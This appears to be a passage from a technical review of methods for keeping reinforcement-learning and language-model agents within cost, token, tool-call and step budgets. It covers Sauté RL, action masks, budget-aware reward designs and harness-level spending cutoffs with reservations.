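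The agent can therefore observe its remaining budget, but nothing prevents it from overspending. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost would stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable cost for finite n rises towards the best cost for infinite n as n grows. This result doesn't guarantee that the best policy for a given finite n stays within the budget.

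As with other finite penalties, accepting a small enough chance of a breach can still lower the expected cost. In the double-pendulum task, the penalty n is 200 and the discount factor is 0.99, so a one-in-a-million chance of a breach adds at most 0.02 to the expected cost.

A larger n was not always safer in training, although in theory it should be. In the double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary task cost is between 0 and 1 per step. The differences were small, and at every n they tried, at least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget of 40.

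When the agent couldn't observe its remaining budget in the double-pendulum task, it became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did the task worse. Hiding the budget made little difference in a simpler pendulum task, where all test episodes began from nearly the same position. The agent had spent about the same amount by any given step in each episode, so it didn't need to observe what remained.

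An agent that sees its remaining budget can also learn a single policy that works for different budgets without retraining. Sootla and colleagues obtained such a policy by starting each training episode with a random budget between 5 and 100.

### What the tests of Sauté RL establish

Sootla and colleagues mostly ran 100 test episodes for each of five random seeds. They describe their policies for the simpler pendulum task as safe with probability one, and none of the test episodes on that task exceeded the budget. But by the rule of three, 100 episodes without a breach for one policy are compatible with a breach probability of up to about 3%. On navigation tasks with a budget of 20, a few episodes exceeded the budget.

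The comparison with CVaR is more informative. Sootla and colleagues also trained agents with a limit on the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, as an approximation to a hard budget. They report these costs from training on two navigation tasks with different robots:

| Robot | Method | Mean cost | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Expected-cost constraint | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| Point | CVaR constraint | 0.93 | 33.02 |
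| Point | Sauté RL | 0.19 | 0 |
| Car | Expected-cost constraint | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| Car | CVaR constraint | 1.02 | 39.00 |
| Car | Sauté RL | 0.22 | 0 |

The CVaR agents had a low mean cost, but their 99% quantiles were well above the budget of 20, so they exceeded it in at least 1% of episodes, even though the constraint applied to exactly this part of the distribution. Sauté RL did much better, but its reward with the point robot was slightly lower (2.77, against 2.96 with the expected-cost constraint). Some of its episodes still had a high cost. With the point robot, the mean cost was 0.19 and at least 99% of episodes had no cost, so the others must have averaged at least 19.

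Sauté RL does not prevent breaches during training. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), introduces Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the real one. Sootla and colleagues chose this schedule because they had observed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. Simmer lowers the training budget again if costs run too high. It aims to reduce the number of breaches, which they say an agent without prior knowledge can hardly avoid altogether.

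The follow-up also argues that agents with an expected-cost constraint should observe their remaining budget. Its example is a robot that can cross a hazardous area by either of two intersecting paths. Each path is safe from start to finish, but switching from one to the other at the intersection exceeds the limit. A robot at the intersection can't tell from its position alone which path it took.

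### An action mask for an equation solver

More recent work tracks the remaining budget in other settings. In *Learning When to Refine*, Tong (2026) studies a neural network that simulates physical systems, such as shallow water, one time step at a time. Its errors accumulate, and a second network can correct small patches of the result. The agent chooses how many corrections to apply at each step (0, 1, 2 or 4), and the total must equal a fixed budget.

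An action mask enforces this by removing choices before the agent picks one. A choice remains available only if it is no larger than the remaining budget and the agent can spend exactly the rest in the steps that are left. Suppose the agent can make 0, 1, 2 or 4 corrections at each step and has three steps to spend a budget of 10. Two steps can use any total from 0 to 6, or 8, so the agent must start with 4 corrections, which leaves 6, or with 2, which leaves 8. The mask removes 0 and 1 because they would leave 10 or 9, which the agent can't spend exactly in two steps.

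This method guarantees that the budget is kept at every step, because the amount each action uses is known exactly in advance. The mask also applies during training, so the agent can't exceed the budget while it learns. With a budget of 32 corrections in the shallow-water task, the trained agent's error was about 5% lower than that of an agent trained to consider only the immediate effect of each correction.

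However, as Tong makes clear, the budget doesn't limit the total amount of computation. Tong's program computes a possible correction for all 64 patches at every step. Over a 71-step simulation, it computes 4,544 corrections and applies 32 of them.

### Budgets that hold only on average

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) train agents from recorded data for tasks where learning by trial and error would be dangerous, such as steering ships through the Singapore Strait. They first estimate the lowest expected future cost possible after each action. The agent may then take an action only if this estimate is within its remaining budget.

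Subtracting each cost from the budget is enough to keep the total within the limit when nothing is random, but not when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent has 10 units left and considers an action that costs nothing and leads with equal probability to a state where finishing costs 2 or one where it costs 12. The expected future cost is 7, which is within the budget, so the action is allowed. If the agent takes it, half the time it will then need 12 units but have only 10, and no action will be permitted.

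Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by changing how they update the budget. Without discounting, the new budget is the lowest expected cost from the next state plus the agent's previous slack. In the example, the slack is 10 − 7 = 3, so the budget becomes 12 + 3 = 15 in the high-cost state and 2 + 3 = 5 in the low-cost state. The agent always has a permitted action, and the two budgets average 10. But in the high-cost state, its budget has risen from 10 to 15 although it has received no more of the resource. The method therefore guarantees only that the expected cost stays within the limit, as Brahmanage and Kumar intended. To keep a hard budget, the agent would have to compare its 10 units with the worst-case cost of 12 and refuse the action.

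Their test results also reflect this. In one navigation task, the mean cost as a share of the limit was 0.79, with a reported spread of ±2.10. If every result had been between 0 and 1, the spread could not have exceeded 0.5, so some results must have been well over the limit.

For tasks that never end, operators often limit the long-run average cost per step. According to Sootla and colleagues, Miguel Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed in 2021 to add the Lagrangian penalty λ, which rises while the agent is failing to meet its limit, to the state. Their analysis shows that some policy of this kind meets the long-run limit with probability one, though Sootla and colleagues doubt that the training algorithm is guaranteed to find it. Meeting a long-run limit also doesn't ensure that the agent stays within a budget, because an agent that spends 1,000 units in its first step and nothing afterwards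 has a long-run average of zero.

### What the guarantee depends on

To refuse every action that could exceed the budget, the operator has to know the most each action could cost, but not how likely that cost is. If the operator's estimate of this maximum is too low, the agent can overspend, and if it is too high, the agent leaves part of its budget unused. Suppose each action really costs 1 unit, but the operator can only be sure that it costs no more than 5. With a budget of 10, the agent can act six times and must then stop with 4 units left, enough for four more actions.

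Before it acts again, the agent also has to know what it has spent. If an earlier action used up to 3 units but the exact amount hasn't been reported yet, the agent must treat all 3 as spent. It must know which next states are possible too, because otherwise it could overlook a dead end.

Some costs have no upper limit, at least in the model. If the fuel for each step is 1 unit plus normally distributed noise, every action has some chance of exceeding any budget, so no policy that has to act is feasible. The operator might be able to impose a physical limit, for example with a valve that closes after a set amount of fuel. If not, the sensible requirement is a chance constraint.

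Tracking the remaining budget is still useful in that case. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the episode has 50 steps, and the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of a breach. Dividing this equally allows a 0.002% chance per step, which is the chance that a step uses more than about 1.41 units. The agent can therefore plan as if no step could use more than 1.41 units. If a plan stays within the budget under this assumption, its true chance of a breach is at most 0.1%, by Boole's inequality.

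If the agent doesn't know the costs and transitions at the start, it can't apply the check reliably until it has learned them. McMahan and Zhu's method can be combined with any standard learning algorithm, but they leave open how to learn without exceeding the budget. Learning within the budget requires prior knowledge, such as a safe starting policy, just as learning under single-step limits does.

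Some algorithms from 2025 are called "anytime safe" because the operator can stop training at any point and have a policy that satisfies the constraint. The label can be confusing because that constraint may only limit expected cost, in which case the policy can still exceed the budget in individual episodes.

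## Language-model agents with limits on tokens, calls and steps

A language-model agent works in turns. The model generates text that may contain reasoning and then an instruction, such as a web search or code to run. A program called a harness carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the model generates its next turn. Each turn costs money and takes computing time, and the operator rarely knows in advance how many turns a task will need. An inference budget limits what the agent may use on one task.

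Agents without a limit can run up large bills. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a system of four research agents in which two got stuck in a loop of clarification requests. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 overruns among agents built with 21 software frameworks. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the count does not show how common they are.

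A step budget limits the number of turns, regardless of their length. A call budget limits requests to outside tools, and a token budget limits the amount of text. An agent that makes ten tool calls in one turn instead of ten uses nine fewer steps but the same number of calls.

The number of tokens counted against a budget can also differ from the number billed. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, describes a task of three requests that uses 19,000 tokens of its budget. Each request resends the conversation so far, but the budget counts each piece of text only once. Altogether, the requests contain about 20,800 tokens of input, and the model generates another 15,000.

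### External cutoffs and natural compliance

A harness can enforce a budget by stopping the agent, which is called an external cutoff. Natural compliance is the probability that the agent finishes within its budget when nothing stops it. A cutoff can still keep an agent with low natural compliance within its budget, but it will often interrupt the agent's work.

Anthropic's task budget relies on the model to stay within it without enforcement. The model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens, which Anthropic's guide calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting enforces a cap on the output of each request but, like other limits on single steps, does not limit the total. The guide's sample code sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a cap of 128,000 per request, so ten requests could generate 1.28 million tokens.

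Models often exceed a budget that they know only from their instructions. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most of the models tested responded to higher prices for tool calls, but they "systematically exceed the budget". Two of them often exceeded it even when a call cost more than $50.

### Training an agent on many budgets

In October 2026, Tom Lamb and colleagues published *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, which tests whether training can improve this behaviour. They trained two fairly small language models, the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps such as Spotify and Venmo. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid, sees only a small part of it at a time, and may send several moves in one turn.

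Each training episode had a budget drawn at random from six values. For the 9B model in AppWorld, these ranged from 10 to 29 steps, 10 to 29 calls, or 896 to 3,904 tokens. Lamb and colleagues based the AppWorld values on the resource use of an agent trained only to succeed. The tightest budget was the 1st percentile of that use, and the loosest was the 90th. They trained a separate policy for each combination of environment and resource, but each policy had to handle all six budgets.

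The agent saw its total budget at the start and its remaining budget after every turn. This is the augmented state described earlier, but without an action mask to remove actions that would exceed the remaining budget.

The training algorithm runs the agent eight times on the same task with the same budget and scores each attempt. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all eight attempts score the same, the agent learns nothing from them.

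### Four ways to score overspending

Let X be the total cost of an episode, B its budget, and R the task reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that depend on the budget, including these four:

- Trunc stops the episode before any action that would take X above B. The score is R for whatever the agent has achieved by then.
- Gate lets the agent continue past its budget. The score is R if X ≤ B and 0 if X > B.
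- Gate-Neg also lets it continue. The score is R if X ≤ B and −1 if X > B.
- Dual gives R if X ≤ B. If X > B, it subtracts a penalty for the size of the overrun and a learned price Λ for overspending at all, so the score is R − ½ min(X/B − 1, 1) − Λ.

Dual comes from a chance constraint that allows overspending in at most 5% of episodes at each budget. Each budget has its own price, which starts at zero and changes after each batch of episodes:

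Λ ← Λ + η(p̂ − 0.05), kept between 0 and ½,

where p̂ is the share of the batch's episodes at that budget that overspent. For the 9B model, η is 0.06, so the price reaches its maximum after nine updates if every episode overspends.

Because each budget has its own constraint, the agent cannot offset overspending on tight budgets by complying with generous ones. It can still offset overspending on some tasks by complying on others, so if 5% of tasks are especially hard, the constraint allows the agent to overspend on every one of them.

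With a budget of 10 steps, the scores are as follows. Under Trunc, the last three outcomes cannot occur.

| Outcome | Gate | Gate-Neg | Dual, Λ = 0 | Dual, Λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 8 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure in 8 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success in 12 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Failure in 12 steps | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Success in 20 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

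Under each of the three rewards that permit overspending, the risk of overspending is sometimes worth taking. Suppose an agent can give up now for a score of 0, or continue with probability p of succeeding within its budget and otherwise overspend. Under Gate, continuing has an expected score of p, so the agent should continue however small p is. Under Gate-Neg, the expected score is p − (1 − p), so the agent should continue whenever p is above ½, even if it has a 40% chance of overspending.

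Under Dual, an agent that has used all 10 steps and is certain to succeed with two more should take them, because it scores at least 0.4 by continuing and 0 by stopping. Lamb and colleagues capped the penalty weight at ½ so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. They therefore do not claim that Dual meets its 5% target.

Dual needs both penalties because the algorithm learns by comparing attempts with each other. If all eight attempts fail the task and exceed a tight budget, the learned penalty lowers every score equally and the agent learns nothing from it. The penalty for the size of the overrun still separates an attempt that took 12 steps from one that took 18, so the agent can learn to use less before it has ever kept within the budget.

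### What the training changed

The untrained 9B model was given the same budget information as the trained agents, but kept to its token budget in fewer than half of episodes across the range tested. With 36 steps, it completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within the budget, and the 4B model completed 19%. Training on task success alone raised these percentages but left natural compliance weak. The better budget-dependent rewards improved both success within the budget and natural compliance, but no method complied perfectly across all budgets and settings.

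Agents trained with Gate or Dual changed when they stopped, and they also made more calls per step when the step budget was smaller. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only on success made about one call per step at either budget. In one BabyAI episode with a budget of seven turns, a trained agent sent seven moves together and finished in four turns.

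The improvement carried over to AppWorld budgets that the agents had not seen in training. Agents trained on step budgets also did better than the two baselines on ASTRA, a separate set of tasks involving email, calendars and contacts.

Lamb and colleagues compared the rewards by how often each agent both succeeded and stayed within its budget. At each budget, they calculated how far each method fell below the best one. Averaged over eight combinations of model, environment and resource, the gap was 2.92 percentage points for Dual, 3.33 for Gate, 6.00 for Gate-Neg and 7.56 for Trunc. The two parts of Dual did much worse on their own, with gaps of 14.01 points for the penalty on size and 7.46 for the learned price.

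Most of these results come from a single training run, so small differences in the ranking mean little. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one setting with the penalty on size alone, three runs differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. The ranking is therefore little reason to prefer Dual to Gate, which is much simpler.

The larger gap between Gate and Trunc may be because Gate scores an attempt that exceeds the budget below one that succeeds within it, so the agent learns to avoid the actions that led to the overrun. Trunc removes everything past the limit, so the agent never learns from it. Trunc was the only one of the four to keep every training episode within its budget, but the agent learned less about how to succeed within that budget.

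Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance, but its agents succeeded somewhat less often. Lamb and colleagues suggest that these agents may hesitate near the limit. High compliance alone does not show that an agent performs well, since one that gives up on its first turn nearly always complies.

Telling an agent how much of its budget remains and penalising overspending make breaches less frequent, but the agent can still take the actions that cause them, so neither method guarantees that the budget is kept. Lamb and colleagues accept that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

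Testing could not replace the cutoff either. The main AppWorld test has 672 runs at each budget, so even if no run went over budget, the rule of three would still allow a breach probability of up to about 0.4%. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs cover only 168 tasks, with four attempts at each.

An operator can combine the two approaches by letting the agent overspend in simulated training and enforcing a cutoff once it is in use. The success rates above estimate how often such an agent would succeed, because they count only tasks completed within the budget.

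### Average and enforced limits in other work

Dual is meant to limit a probability, whereas *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits an average. It trains models that answer mathematics problems in a single response of length L, and requires E[L] ≤ B over all the training problems so that hard problems can use more tokens than easy ones.

One method subtracts λ max(L/B − 1, 0) from the reward, where L is the answer's length and B is the budget, and raises λ when the average length in a batch is above B. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty would also reward the model for shortening answers that are already within the budget. When the model was trained with that penalty, its answers became extremely short and poor early in training.

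With the budget B set to 2,000 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2,462 tokens across four mathematics benchmarks, down from 5,176 before training. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.3%. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, it averaged 3,976 tokens. The overall average exceeded the budget because the constraint applied to the training problems, where answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens, while the limit in the tests was about 32,000.

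By contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, enforce their limit. Each tool has a budget of calls for each question, and the run stops when any tool's budget runs out. They show the model how many calls it has used and how many remain, but do not train it.

On 500 software-repair tasks with a limit of 50 calls, this display of the remaining calls raised the share of tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%. The average number of calls hardly changed (46.0 without the display and 45.7 with it). The limit would have held without the display, but the display helped the agent use its calls better.

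Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) also enforce a spending limit in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*. Their agents buy tool calls whose results are uncertain, and a planner predicts which tools they will need later and what these will cost.

### Bounding the cost of a call in advance

A limit on steps is easy to enforce exactly, because each step uses one unit of the budget and the harness can block the next one. A limit on tool calls is almost as easy to enforce, but one piece of code can make hundreds of calls in a loop, so the harness must check each call as the code runs instead of only counting them afterward.

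Tokens and money are harder to limit, because the exact number of tokens a model request uses, and so what it costs, is known only after the model has responded. Ye and Tan point out that a monitor of past usage can block the next request but can't keep one already in progress from exceeding the budget. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. They still report no violations in 50 trials, but by this they mean that the budgets given to the agents never added up to more than the total budget.

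Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a spending cap with the same limitation. The platform checks the total before each model request and stops issuing requests once the total reaches the cap, but lets any request in progress finish. A session with a cap of 50 cents can therefore end at 53. If n agents share the budget and one request costs at most m, the overrun is at most nm. An operator who knows m can keep spending within a limit by setting the cap nm below it.

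Alternatively, the harness can allow a new request only if

amount spent + amount reserved for requests in progress + m ≤ B.

It can calculate m from the length of the input, the cap on output and the prices. When the request finishes, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost. Khan built a program that works this way but estimates m instead of calculating it exactly. By default, the program reserves four to six times what a request actually costs. A single agent gets the difference back after each request, so this matters little, but many agents working at once can tie up most of a budget. Measuring the input exactly brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each request.

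The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the input estimate. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubles a simple estimate, and in tests the true figure was up to 1.88 times the estimate before doubling, which leaves little room for a worse case. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, arguing that providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output cap does not limit. This excludes Anthropic's reasoning models, although Anthropic says its cap covers all generated tokens, including thinking.

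Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance before making a request. Suppose $4 remains and two agents are about to make requests that could cost $3 each. If both check the balance before either reserves any money, both requests are allowed and the total can exceed the budget by $2. When Khan tested agents that checked and reserved separately, they overspent in all 30 runs. With a counter that checked and reserved in a single operation, they never overspent in 30 runs.

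### Leaving enough to finish

Even with an exact cutoff, an operator can pay for a run and get no result. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a worked example for Anthropic's customers, asks an agent for a report on a software market and caps its spending at $0.10. The platform stopped the agent at $0.12, after 11 tool calls and before it had written anything. Because the platform pauses a session instead of deleting it, Avilla could raise the cap to $5 and let the agent continue. The finished report cost $1.83 in total, about 18 times the original budget.

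If the budget cannot be raised, the harness has to reserve enough of it for the final report, just as the drone in the earlier example had to keep enough charge to fly home. It should refuse another search if the search and the report together could use more than what remains. The agent then has to write the report from what it has found. If the agent has been changing files or making bookings, the reserve must also cover completing or undoing any change that would do harm if left half finished.
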